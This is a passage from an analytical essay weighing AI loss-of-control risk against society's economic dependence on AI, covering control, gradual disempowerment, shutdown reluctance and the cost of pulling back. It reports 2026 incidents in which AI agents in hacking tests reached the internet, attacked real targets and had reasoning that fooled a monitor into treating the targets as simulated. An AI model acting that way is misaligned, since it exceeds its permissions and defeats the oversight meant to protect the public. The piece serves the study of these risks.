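The permanence of losing control justifies giving it priority only if the probability is more than negligible. Otherwise, people would have to put every imaginable doomsday ahead of every real problem. Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, estimates the probability at about 10% for the next year, but people could think that figure is much too high and still believe the danger deserves priority.

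Economic dependence could also be permanent. In Carvalho's worst case, AI leaves most of humanity poor and powerless without disobeying its owners. A reader who finds that more plausible than a takeover could use the same reasoning to put dependence first. The comparison with a recession counters Sacks's worry about lost growth, but not Carvalho's worst case.

### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species. They argue that AI is a normal technology, as electricity and the internet are, and that it could transform society but people can keep control of it without drastic measures. Some readers misunderstood the word "normal", and Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as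 normal technology* (2025) that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

The incidents of 2026 were an obvious test of this view. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, treat them primarily as security failures. They argue that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They also argue that a rogue agent is not catastrophic in itself, because it needs a particular way to do great damage, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and people can build defences against each of these.

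They therefore think developers would do more good by spending extra money on AI control than on alignment. Alignment is meant to give a system the right aims, whereas control is meant to prevent harm even if those aims are wrong, for example by isolating agents and monitoring what they do. Kapoor and Narayanan think control can keep pace with more capable models if companies invest in it and governments hold them liable for what their agents do, though they don't claim that control is a solved problem.

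They also expect problems to become visible early. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. If this pattern continues, people will get many small warnings before a large disaster and can learn from them, as they have from accidents with other technologies.

This serious objection targets the weakest part of the argument. If control works, a system could have the wrong aims and never get the chance to act on them. But control depends partly on alignment. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its own incidents. Its new monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

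Small warnings help only if somebody acts on them. OpenAI had a warning in May and didn't grasp its importance until July. A more capable group of agents might need much less than two months and leave fewer traces.

Kapoor and Narayanan now think they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, rather than when the public uses them. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. These concessions matter because a theory that expects people to keep control of AI depends on companies taking such precautions.

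Still, their practical advice doesn't conflict much with giving loss of control priority. They agree that preventing such incidents is urgent. If they are right that known methods work and that companies have neglected them, a fairly small effort could reduce the risk a good deal.

### Did the incidents happen only because of the tests?

All of these agents were in hacking tests, where the testers had asked them to break into something and had switched off some of the safeguards that protect the public versions. The agents in Anthropic's own tests reached the internet by mistake, but AISI deliberately gave the agents in its tests access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would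 have blocked the three cases it studied in depth.

So we can't infer from the incidents how often an ordinary customer's AI agent would attack a stranger, though such attacks are probably very rare. After finding its fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no others as bad. But most of those records came from situations where a model had little opportunity to attack anyone. The search also covered only one company, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

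But a takeover could begin inside the company developing the AI. Developers run their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Even before the hacking test, agents had found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages during training.

Safeguards can block an attack without removing the tendency that led to it. That may be enough for a company that keeps its safeguards on and doesn't release its models for download. It helps less with models that anyone can download and modify, and OpenAI expects some of those to reach comparable abilities soon.

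Some evidence suggests that training can reduce the tendency itself. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. In every case the newer models first wrote, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. But Mythos 5 had written the same thing when its targets were real, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take harmful behaviour seriously even when a model writes that nobody real will get hurt.

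## The view that dependence makes loss of control more likely

Suppose a bank learns that the AI system approving its loans may have picked up the wrong goals. If the bank still employs loan officers, it can switch the system off that afternoon. But if it dismissed them two years ago, it can't make loans without the system, so its managers will badly want the warning to be wrong.

Cases like this are why some people refuse to choose between the two risks. The bank has a working off switch and the legal right to use it, but may be afraid to. Similarly, a society could hand over so much of its work and decision-making to AI that people had little say in what happened, even if no AI system ever disobeyed an order.

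### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and five other researchers named the larger version "gradual disempowerment" in January 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) explains that they contrast it with the usual story of a sudden takeover. They expect it to happen as AI overtakes human experts in one field after another. Their argument starts from the observation that the economy, culture and the state have served people partly because these systems could not work without people.

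An employer with 500 staff has to pay them enough to stay, and has to listen if they all object to something. If AI did their work more cheaply, the staff would lose their wages and their say in what the company does. They would also lose influence as customers, since most people's spending money comes from wages. The economy could still keep growing, with companies mostly serving one another and their few owners.

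Culture has depended on people to write songs, teach children and repeat jokes, so ideas have spread only through people willing to pass them on. AI can now produce much of this material, and it can also keep people company. Kulveit and colleagues worry that culture would change in ways people did not choose, possibly through material that exploits their weaknesses. For example, a teenager might get her music, news and advice from systems a company had tuned to hold her attention.

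Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. This gives citizens some leverage, because officials can refuse an illegal order and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that got its revenue from AI companies and used AI to do its paperwork and policing could be very efficient while leaving citizens no way to take part or object.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave a historical version of the argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin. For most of history, ordinary people had almost no control over their governments. Duvenaud thinks democracy spread because of competition between countries rather than moral enlightenment. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies and more productive economies. If AI did the fighting and the work, that advantage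 would disappear, and democracy might prove to be a brief exception.

This argument relies heavily on one explanation of democracy. Oil states offer a partial test of that explanation, because their governments can fund themselves from oil and need taxpayers less. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So strong institutions may outlast the need for taxpayers that helped create them, at least for some decades.

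The few firms that supply the AI benefit in Carvalho's scenario. In gradual disempowerment, even the owners could lose out, because a chief executive who insists on making decisions himself may lose business to a rival who leaves them to AI.

In *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence*, the spoken version of a blog about AI, Ajeya Cotra describes a future in which competition has led people to let AI make all the most important decisions. In 2023 she called this the "obsolescence regime". For almost any task, people would rather ask an AI than a person, because the AI would be cheaper, faster and perhaps cleverer. Anyone who refused to rely on AI would fall behind. A country with human generals could expect to lose a war against one with AI generals, so even a government that distrusted AI might put it in charge of the army.

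People would probably notice all this, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing would be enough, because losing influence in one area makes it harder to resist in the others. For example, voters who wanted to protect jobs could demand a tax on AI, but their government would rely on AI companies for revenue, and AI-generated news would have helped shape the voters' opinions.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate decisions to AI may still be able to overrule it, replace it or change the rules. They consider disempowerment permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. A formal right to take decisions back is not enough to keep that possibility open. If a town council lets AI handle planning applications for ten years, the law may still allow councillors to reject its decisions, but the town may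 no longer employ anyone who can assess an application.

### Collapse after many smaller failures

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until even a modest trigger can cause a collapse from which it cannot recover.

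For example, AI-written propaganda might leave a country unable to agree on who won an election. Over the next few years, its banks and hospitals might dismiss the people who knew how to work without AI. A cyberattack that the country would once have recovered from in a week could then stop payments and medical care at the same time. Too few people would be left to restart them by hand, and there would be no government that everyone trusted to coordinate the work.

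This differs from gradual disempowerment, which could end in a rich and orderly society where people have little influence. But dependence contributes to both, by taking away people's influence or by removing the spare capacity a society needs after a shock.

Researchers usually treat surveillance, misinformation and job losses as social risks, separate from existential ones. Kasirzadeh thinks this separation is a mistake if social harms can add up to an existential catastrophe. On her view, people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction could work on some of the same problems.

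She does not estimate how much damage a society could take before it collapsed, and history suggests that it could be a great deal. Between 1914 and 1945 Europe suffered two world wars, an influenza pandemic and a depression, and it still recovered. An accumulative catastrophe therefore requires something that prevents recovery, as well as many harms. Lost skills might prevent it, although the evidence on them is still limited.

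### Why operators might not use the off switch

The bank's problem is easier to study than the fate of democracy. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) study it with a method that engineers use in safety-critical industries. The method describes a system as a controller that sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. Engineers then look for reasons why a necessary command might not arrive, arrive too late, or stop too soon.

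One way control can be lost is that the controller knows it should act but is unwilling to. Barrett and colleagues trace this reluctance to several kinds of dependence. Dependence is economic when a company would lose revenue or fall behind its rivals, and operational when an essential service would stop. It is political when powerful people have invested heavily in AI and resist limits that would reduce their returns. Dependence can also be psychological. A manager who has staked her reputation on a system may find it hard to admit that anything is wrong with it, so she may never weigh the consequences of shutting it down.

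Controls can also weaken when nothing goes wrong. A regulator may relax its rules after several years without an accident, even if that was only luck. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and formal checks whenever a system changes, so that somebody notices the weakness before it leads to an accident.

Their analysis covers only a simple case where people control one system that is already running. It shows how dependence could stop people from acting, but does not estimate how often this happens. The American government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 is weak evidence on that question, because customers had other models to turn to.

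The forum essay *Can't we just unplug it?* responds to a question that officials at the British Foreign Office asked its author. The author compares AI to organisations that are "too big to fail", and asks who the "we" in the question is. A regulator may want to unplug a system that a small business needs in order to stay open, which gives the owner a reason to fight the regulator. The less certain the danger, the harder it is for everyone to agree. Companies competing for customers also have an incentive to make their products hard to give up.

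The author expects that resistance to shutting down AI systems may soon come as much from emotional dependence and misplaced concern for AI welfare as from economic dependence. People who think of a chatbot as a friend might oppose a shutdown even if a free replacement were available, so a backup system that keeps a bank running would not address their objection.

Switching a system off may also fail to solve the problem. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that an off switch often works well for a model running on known machines. But it works only if people notice the danger in time, can find and reach everything causing it, and don't create a worse danger by shutting the system down. If the bank's system has already approved thousands of bad loans, or passed its assessments to software at other banks, switching it off will not undo that.

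Sienicki and Sienicki recommend fallbacks, retained human expertise and practised procedures for switching over. The fallback has to be independent of whatever went wrong. A second copy of the same model would keep processing loans after a data centre fire, but it would have the same wrong goals as the first.

AI developers could face this problem too. Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely increasingly on AI for their safety work. Checking everything the AI does would slow them down, but not checking may give it the power to take over. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had already run into this with their own AI tools. A developer that suspected its best model was misaligned might have to switch off the tool it was relying on to investigate.

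### How much reluctance adds to the danger

An example with invented numbers shows how dependence and misalignment interact. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system already in use is dangerously misaligned, and that a misaligned system will cause a disaster unless someone stops it in time. If the operator has a 90% chance of stopping it in time, the chance of disaster is 10% of 5%, or 0.5%.

Now suppose that the operator comes to depend on the system and hesitates, so that the chance of stopping it in time falls to 50%. The chance of disaster rises to 50% of 5%, or 2.5%. The risk is five times as high, although the AI has not changed. To get back to 0.5% through alignment alone, researchers would have to cut the chance of dangerous misalignment from 5% to 1%.

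Dependence doesn't replace misalignment as a concern, because the added risk is small if misalignment is unlikely. If the chance of misalignment were only 0.1%, the same hesitation would raise the chance of disaster from 0.01% to 0.05%, which is still five times as high but far less alarming. Someone who thinks dangerous misalignment is very unlikely therefore has little reason to worry about this mechanism, though they might still worry about gradual disempowerment, which does not require misalignment.

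Hesitation can be perfectly rational. Suppose the operator receives a warning and thinks there is a probability *p* that it is correct. Shutting the system down costs *C* whether or not the warning is correct. If it is correct, shutting down avoids a loss of *L*. Leaving the system running therefore has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, and the operator should shut it down if

*p* × *L* > *C*, which means *p* > *C* / *L*.

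If $200 billion is at stake and a shutdown costs $10 billion, the threshold for shutting down is a 5% chance (10/200) that the warning is correct. If dependence has raised the cost of a shutdown to $100 billion, the threshold is 50%. An operator who thinks the chance is 20% should shut down in the first case and carry on in the second, even though the danger is the same.

The threshold also depends on how much of the damage a shutdown would prevent. If it would prevent only half, the loss avoided falls to $100 billion, and the thresholds rise to 10% and 100%. At the higher cost, even an operator certain of the danger would gain nothing by stopping.

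A company may also ignore losses that fall on other people. If it is worth $50 billion and can't lose more than that, its threshold for a shutdown that costs $10 billion is 20%, while the threshold for society as a whole is 5%. Making companies liable for the harm they cause would help only up to the point where they went bankrupt.

Dependence matters less, in theory, when the potential loss is enormous. If the loss were $200 trillion, someone who counted all of it should accept a $100 billion shutdown if the warning had even a 0.05% chance of being correct. But hardly anyone could be 99.95% sure that a serious warning was false, so a government that followed this rule might shut systems down constantly. It would face great pressure to ignore the rule, and the pressure would grow with the cost of each shutdown.

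If a fallback of trained staff and a simpler backup system could reduce the cost of a shutdown from $100 billion to $10 billion, the operator could act on much weaker evidence. Many of those shutdowns would be mistakes, since a warning with a credence of exactly 5% would be false 19 times out of 20. But the operator could better afford those mistakes, and the same fallback would help in an ordinary outage. People who disagree about which risk is bigger could therefore agree to pay for it.

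### Would people let this happen?

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both leave out much of how societies behave. Both describe several parts of society affecting one another, but only in ways that make matters worse. He objects that they depict "a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition", when history is full of conflict and organised resistance.

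He also thinks they pay too little attention to how people interpret events. If customers believe a healthy bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, which may make it fail. In the same way, people who expect AI to make them powerless may form movements and demand new laws before it does, and others may organise to oppose them. Some countries may adopt AI much more slowly than others, and a trend that looks steady today could reverse.

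Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Cotra's example of the generals is a partial answer, since a country may feel that it has to adopt a technology because its enemy has. But countries have sometimes agreed to forgo a technology, as they did with biological weapons.

Critics are right that nobody has shown that disempowerment would happen smoothly or that people would put up with it. But past resistance often worked because those in power needed the people resisting. Factory workers won shorter hours partly by going on strike, and a strike does little harm to an employer who has replaced the strikers with AI. Voting and protest don't depend on work in the same way, but by Duvenaud's argument they could weaken too. People would have the best chance of changing course while employers and governments still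 needed them.

Jedlička's argument is not very reassuring either. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause social upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". His list of neglected social forces also includes emotional attachment to AI and the difficulty of leaving a path once a society has invested in it, both of which would make a shutdown harder. His objection also does little to address the bank's problem, because its managers can be afraid to switch off one system whatever happens to society at large.

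### Would aligned AI protect people's influence?

Some people accept that humans may come to depend on AI almost completely, but think this would be safe if the AI were aligned. An aligned AI would warn a bank that it was about to lose its last loan officers. It could tell voters which laws would weaken their influence and help them organise against those laws. People already rely, without becoming powerless, on doctors and lawyers who know far more than they do. If this is right, alignment should come first, because solving it would also solve much of the dependence problem.

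Much depends on whose intentions the AI follows. An AI that does what its users want could warn a hospital's managers that dismissing their radiologists would leave the region with too few. The managers could understand the warning and go ahead anyway, because their own hospital would still save money.

AI could help with that problem too, for example by drafting an agreement under which all the hospitals paid for a shared reserve of radiologists. It might also make such agreements easier to monitor. So aligned AI would probably make gradual disempowerment less likely, as long as enough people wanted to prevent it and still had the power to act on the AI's advice.

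They would also need to know that the AI was aligned. A misaligned adviser could give advice that sounded just as sensible, and people who had lost the relevant skills would struggle to tell the difference. If the bank's system recommends dismissing the last loan officers, the managers should ask someone who understands lending and doesn't rely on the system to check that advice, and the loan officers may be the only people left who can.

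## What pulling back from AI would cost

A bank that receives a warning about its AI has to know what a shutdown would cost before it can decide whether to act. A country does too, but its costs depend heavily on how it pulls back. Economists have studied the end of the data-centre build-out in some detail. Their estimates of what slower development would cost vary enormously, and they have barely measured the cost of withdrawing AI that people already use.

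### Ending the data-centre build-out

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that American AI projects will absorb about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.6% of each year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. The build-out would be larger relative to the economy than the railway or highway booms were.

Investment in information-processing equipment contributed 0.8 percentage points to American growth in the first quarter of 2026, and software nearly 0.6, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew 2% in the first quarter, helped by AI boom* (2026). Together they made up about 70% of the quarter's growth, close to the 75% that Sacks attributed to AI. These figures make it easy to conclude that the economy would sink without so much spending.

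These gross figures overstate how much the spending adds to GDP, because they don't subtract imports and most of the equipment comes from abroad. If an American company pays $1 million for servers made in Taiwan, statisticians add $1 million to investment and then subtract $1 million for imports, since GDP counts only what the country itself produces. The purchase adds nothing to American GDP, so cancelling it would not reduce GDP.

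In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, three Federal Reserve economists, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), allowed for imports and put AI's contribution in the same quarter at about 0.73 percentage points. That is about a third of the revised growth rate of 2.1% (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. But he did not separate out data centre construction, which is mostly American work.

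Subtracting imports still doesn't show what would happen without the build-out, because the rest of the economy would change too. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. But he told Fortune (2025) that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown more.

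A year later, Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, tried to estimate how much more. He used FRB/US, a 284-equation model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff have relied on since 1996. He fed in the extra spending on data centres and their equipment, relative to its earlier trend, which had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75% of this extra spending went on imports (about 90% for computers but only 10% for construction), leaving roughly 0.3% of GDP for American goods and labour. He also assumed that the Federal Reserve would respond to stronger demand as it usually does, by raising interest rates, which holds back house-building.

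In the simulation, the build-out alone had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. When Furman added the boom in AI shares, the effects grew to 0.6% and 0.3 points. These larger effects amount to roughly $200 billion a year in an economy of about $34 trillion, and about half a million fewer unemployed people.

The model works much the same way in reverse. If the build-out stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Furman describes this as "nothing resembling a recession", though he adds that the estimate comes from just one model.

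How much of the extra spending supports American jobs depends heavily on the share that goes to imports. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, suggested in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* that imports could easily be a third or more of the equipment. If only a third of the extra spending went abroad, the part that supported American jobs would be nearly three times as large as Furman assumed. Federal Reserve data are closer to Furman's figure. According to *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (2026), imports had reached almost 100% of spending on high-tech equipment by 2025, or 60% after subtracting exports.

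Capital Economics, a consultancy, also expects a mild effect. Its chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimates that a pullback would cut American growth by about 0.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). His colleague Stephen Brown thinks investment would decline gradually, because data centres take years to build and developers would probably finish the ones they had started. But he is describing a fall in new investment while customers still want AI. If a government ordered construction to stop, contractors would have to abandon half-built sites, and the loss would come sooner.

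The imports that limit the damage to the United States are other countries' exports. Shearing expects Taiwan and Korea to suffer more because they supply so much of the equipment. The Bank for International Settlements' *Progress and peril* describes how demand for chips and data storage has spread the benefits of the boom across Asia. An American ban on building data centres could therefore hurt a chip worker in Taiwan, who would have no vote on it, more than an electrician in Virginia.

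### Would the money and workers find other uses?

A reader asked Yglesias whether an international agreement to slow AI would burst the bubble and sink the economy, leaving politicians with little choice but to keep racing. Yglesias attributes this worry to "partial equilibrium thinking", which subtracts data centres from growth while holding everything else fixed. He suspects that the Trump administration made the same mistake in deciding to champion the industry.

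Some evidence suggests that AI is using resources other industries want. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, cites widespread reports of businesses that can't find construction workers, and notes that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. Furman found that spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power had fallen by 13% over the past year, after adjusting for costs. If data centre construction stopped, some of those workers could build warehouses, and lower interest rates would encourage people to build houses.

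But AI didn't cause all of that decline, so ending the build-out wouldn't reverse all of it. EPI blames weak investment elsewhere partly on tariff uncertainty and deportations. A company that has postponed a factory because it doesn't know what tariff it will pay on steel won't start building just because electricians are easier to hire.

The economics blogger Noah Smith is much more pessimistic. New York and Texas had both paused data-centre construction by August 2026. Smith warns in Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* that if most states did the same, it would "choke off the main engine of U.S. growth", cost many people their jobs and damage their retirement savings. He thinks limits could be good in the long run, though, because AI might otherwise compete with people for energy. His warning about jobs is hard to reconcile with the import figures, but he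 has a stronger case on retirement savings.

### What a fall in share prices would do

Share prices matter more than construction in most of these estimates. Furman notes that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. If those shares fell, households would have less wealth and spend less.

EPI worked out how large the effect of a general fall might be. Share prices stood at about 40 times company earnings, and EPI considered a fall to 30 times, slightly above the long-run average. That would be a drop of a quarter. Households owned about $40 trillion of shares, so they would lose $10 trillion. Economists usually estimate that people spend about two cents less for every dollar of share wealth they lose, which gives

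$10 trillion × 0.02 = $200 billion.

This is about 0.65% of GDP. EPI thinks such a fall would slow growth substantially but probably wouldn't push a healthy economy into recession. Relative to the size of the economy, the loss of wealth would be about half that of the 2008 crisis. Much of the wealth lost then was in homes, and people cut spending two or three times as much for each dollar lost on a house as for each dollar lost on shares.

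The two-cent estimate is uncertain too. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), Chinn cites an estimate of 2.7 cents, which would raise the loss of spending from $200 billion to $270 billion. He considers a smaller fall in share values, of about $3 trillion, which at 2.7 cents would reduce household spending by about $80 billion. He doesn't expect this to make the economy shrink, because consumption had grown by 2.5% over the previous year. But he isn't sure, because he thinks a disorderly fall would also create uncertainty, which makes people and companies spend less.

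EPI is the most worried of the four. Its *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that AI investment and the wealth effect together add more than a percentage point to growth, and EPI had earlier warned that quickly losing about that much could bring the economy close to a recession. Furman's estimate is lower, largely because he assumes more imports and assumes the Federal Reserve would offset part of the change. Even EPI's figure falls far short of Sacks's warning that stopping AI would halt the economy.

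Whoever ended the build-out would be responsible for only part of this cost. EPI considers the stock market a bubble that could deflate at any time, and Capital Economics already expects AI investment to fall in 2028. If they are right, a government that stopped construction in 2027 would mostly bring forward a loss that was coming anyway, though it would be blamed for it.

### Why debt could make a crash worse

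When the internet bubble burst in 2000, most of the losers were shareholders. The collapse of house prices a few years later did far more damage, because banks and other lenders had financed the houses with debt. When borrowers defaulted, lenders could not pay their own debts, and the defaults spread through the financial system.

Early in 2026 EPI saw little danger of this with AI, because companies were funding most of the build-out from their profits. But according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), the major AI companies had already begun in late 2025 to invest more than their operations brought in, and raised over $100 billion of new debt. Van Nieuwerburgh expects five large technology companies to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. They also have large lease commitments that don't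 yet appear on their balance sheets, which makes it harder for investors to see how much they owe.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is particularly concerned about circular deals. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which promises to spend it on chips. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses its investment and its expected sales, and lenders who relied on those sales may not be repaid. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

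Governments may also find it harder to help. EPI recommends the usual recession remedies of lower interest rates and money for struggling families. Vamvakidis and Wu think governments have much less room for this than they used to, because public debt is high and inflation has returned. But an end to the build-out would reduce inflation by cutting demand, so the Federal Reserve would probably have some room to lower rates, though finding the money for families would be harder.

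The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) describes an earlier scenario in which a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter lending reduce global growth by 0.4 percent relative to the IMF's forecast. It adds that losses could be larger if technology investment fell sharply and AI raised productivity less than hoped.

Furman's estimate of half a point is therefore reasonable for an orderly end to the build-out, but unreliable for a panic. His model treats a bust roughly as a boom in reverse, whereas real busts can set off defaults that have no counterpart in a boom. A government could reduce this danger by announcing limits well in advance. It could also restrict how much banks lend to the AI industry, as Vamvakidis and Wu advise, which would be sensible even if nobody intended to pull back.

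### Slowing the development of new models

Slower development would leave existing services running, so its main cost would be lost economic growth. The size of that loss depends on what faster progress would have delivered. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes possible economic effects in 2030 that range from barely noticeable to unprecedented.

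The paper treats the economy as a collection of tasks. AI's effect depends mainly on how many tasks it can help with, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much it raises productivity when they do. In the "substantial" scenario, AI can help with 30% of tasks in 2030 and people use it for 40% of those, so they use it for 12% of all tasks and are about 57% more productive at them. The "modest" scenario uses lower numbers, and the "extreme" scenario uses higher ones.

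| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Total labour income compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |

Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to these scenarios. They asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI, and the typical answers were close to the substantial scenario. But about 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

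The scenarios exaggerate what a slowdown would cost because they compare an economy that has AI with one that doesn't. A more useful comparison assumes that all of AI's economic effects arrive one year late, which would leave the country missing one year of extra growth in 2030. GDP would be about 0.4% lower in the modest scenario, 3% lower in the substantial one and 12% or 13% lower in the extreme one. The same delay would therefore cost about thirty times as much in the extreme scenario as in the modest one.

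Even a freeze on new models would leave room for growth, because people use today's AI for only a small part of what it can do. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI can currently help with about 14% of tasks and that people use it for about a tenth of those. If the 14% never rose but people came to use AI for 40% of those tasks, as in the substantial scenario, they would be using it for 5.6% of all tasks, more than in the modest scenario. This supports the idea that growth would continue during a freeze, but it gives no reason to expect growth above 5% a year.

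Most of the forgone income would have gone to people who own capital. In the extreme scenario, capital income is 81% higher than it would be without AI, while labour income barely changes and nearly one in eight workers is unemployed. Workers as a group earn more in the substantial scenario, so they might prefer slower progress unless they trusted the government to share out the gains.

The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, which is a serious gap for anyone using it to judge a slowdown. The losses from slowing down are largest in the extreme scenario, but AI also advances fastest there, so people would have the least time to learn to control it. GDP is also a poor measure of some benefits. If a cure arrives a year late, the people who die in the meantime lose far more than their contribution to output.

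A slowdown could also hurt share prices even if construction continued, because investors are paying for profits they expect AI companies to make. Chinn mentions a change in the policy outlook as one possible trigger for a fall. Delaying frontier development by a few months would probably affect prices less than banning construction, but this is a guess. Being wrong about this would matter less if AI companies borrowed less.

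### Withdrawing AI already in use

Economists know far less about what would happen if people had to stop using the AI they already have. Carollo, Crane and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that most American firms were using AI only lightly or not at all. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, when the effects on productivity and jobs still appeared small. This suggests that the average firm could manage without AI, perhaps with some inconvenience.

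The numbers in the Anthropic Institute's paper give a rough estimate of the cost. If people use AI for a tenth of the 14% of tasks it can help with, they use it for 1.4% of all tasks. Korinek and colleagues put the current gain on each of those tasks at 35% to 57%. Going back to working without AI would then cost somewhat less than half a percent of GDP.

That figure is almost certainly too low for a sudden withdrawal. It assumes that the people who used to do the work are available to resume it immediately. It also assumes that losing one task doesn't disrupt others, but a shop that can't take payments soon has no work for its delivery drivers.

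The same paper contains a way to represent this. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks are complements, so extra work on one task only partly makes up for missing work on another. With the value they chose for this, and if nobody had time to move workers or equipment between tasks, total output as a fraction of normal would be

*Y* = 1 / Σ(*w* / *q*).

Here *w* is each task's normal share of spending, *q* is how much of the task still gets done as a fraction of normal, and Σ means the sum over all tasks. Suppose that payments and similar tasks make up 1% of the economy and fall to a tenth of their normal level. The sum is 0.99 + 0.01/0.1, or 1.09, so output drops to 1/1.09 of normal. That is a loss of about 8%, compared with 0.9% if we simply subtract the missing work. Korinek and colleagues didn't design their model for this purpose, and in practice people would improvise. But the example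 shows how losing AI could do a lot of damage even if only a small share of the economy relied on it, when other work depends on that share.

The macroeconomic simulations can't capture the cost of losing AI that firms already depend on. Furman changed investment and share prices but left out any productivity gains from AI. When he simulated a reversal, construction stopped and shares fell, but a bank's existing software could still approve loans. Korinek and colleagues include AI's effect on work, but they compare against an economy that never adopted AI, where an insurer still has its 400 claims handlers. An insurer that dismissed them and then lost its AI would be much worse off.

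Real withdrawals have been too narrow to settle what pulling back from AI would cost. Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023, the Pentagon's removal of Claude and the June 2026 order against Anthropic each took away one company's models and left others available. The cost of a wider withdrawal is rising. In the substantial scenario, the share of tasks done with AI grows more than eightfold between mid-2026 and 2030, and cognitive employment falls by 3.9%, so some of the people who could have taken the work back will have left for other jobs.

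## How easily AI can be replaced, by people or by other AI

A bank that has to switch off its AI lending system can install another company's system or have loan officers make the decisions again, but many banks could do only one of these. Switching systems requires a good enough alternative and engineers who can connect it, while going back to loan officers requires enough people who still know how to judge a borrower.

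There are several good chatbots, so no single company is indispensable, and customers could switch if their supplier went bankrupt. Switching would help less if the leading models shared a fault, as several did in AISI's replayed hacking challenge, and a bank that relied on them would then need its loan officers.

In nearly all the real cases so far where an AI system was replaced, the replacement was another AI system. The evidence about doing without AI comes mostly from small studies of individual skills.

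### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

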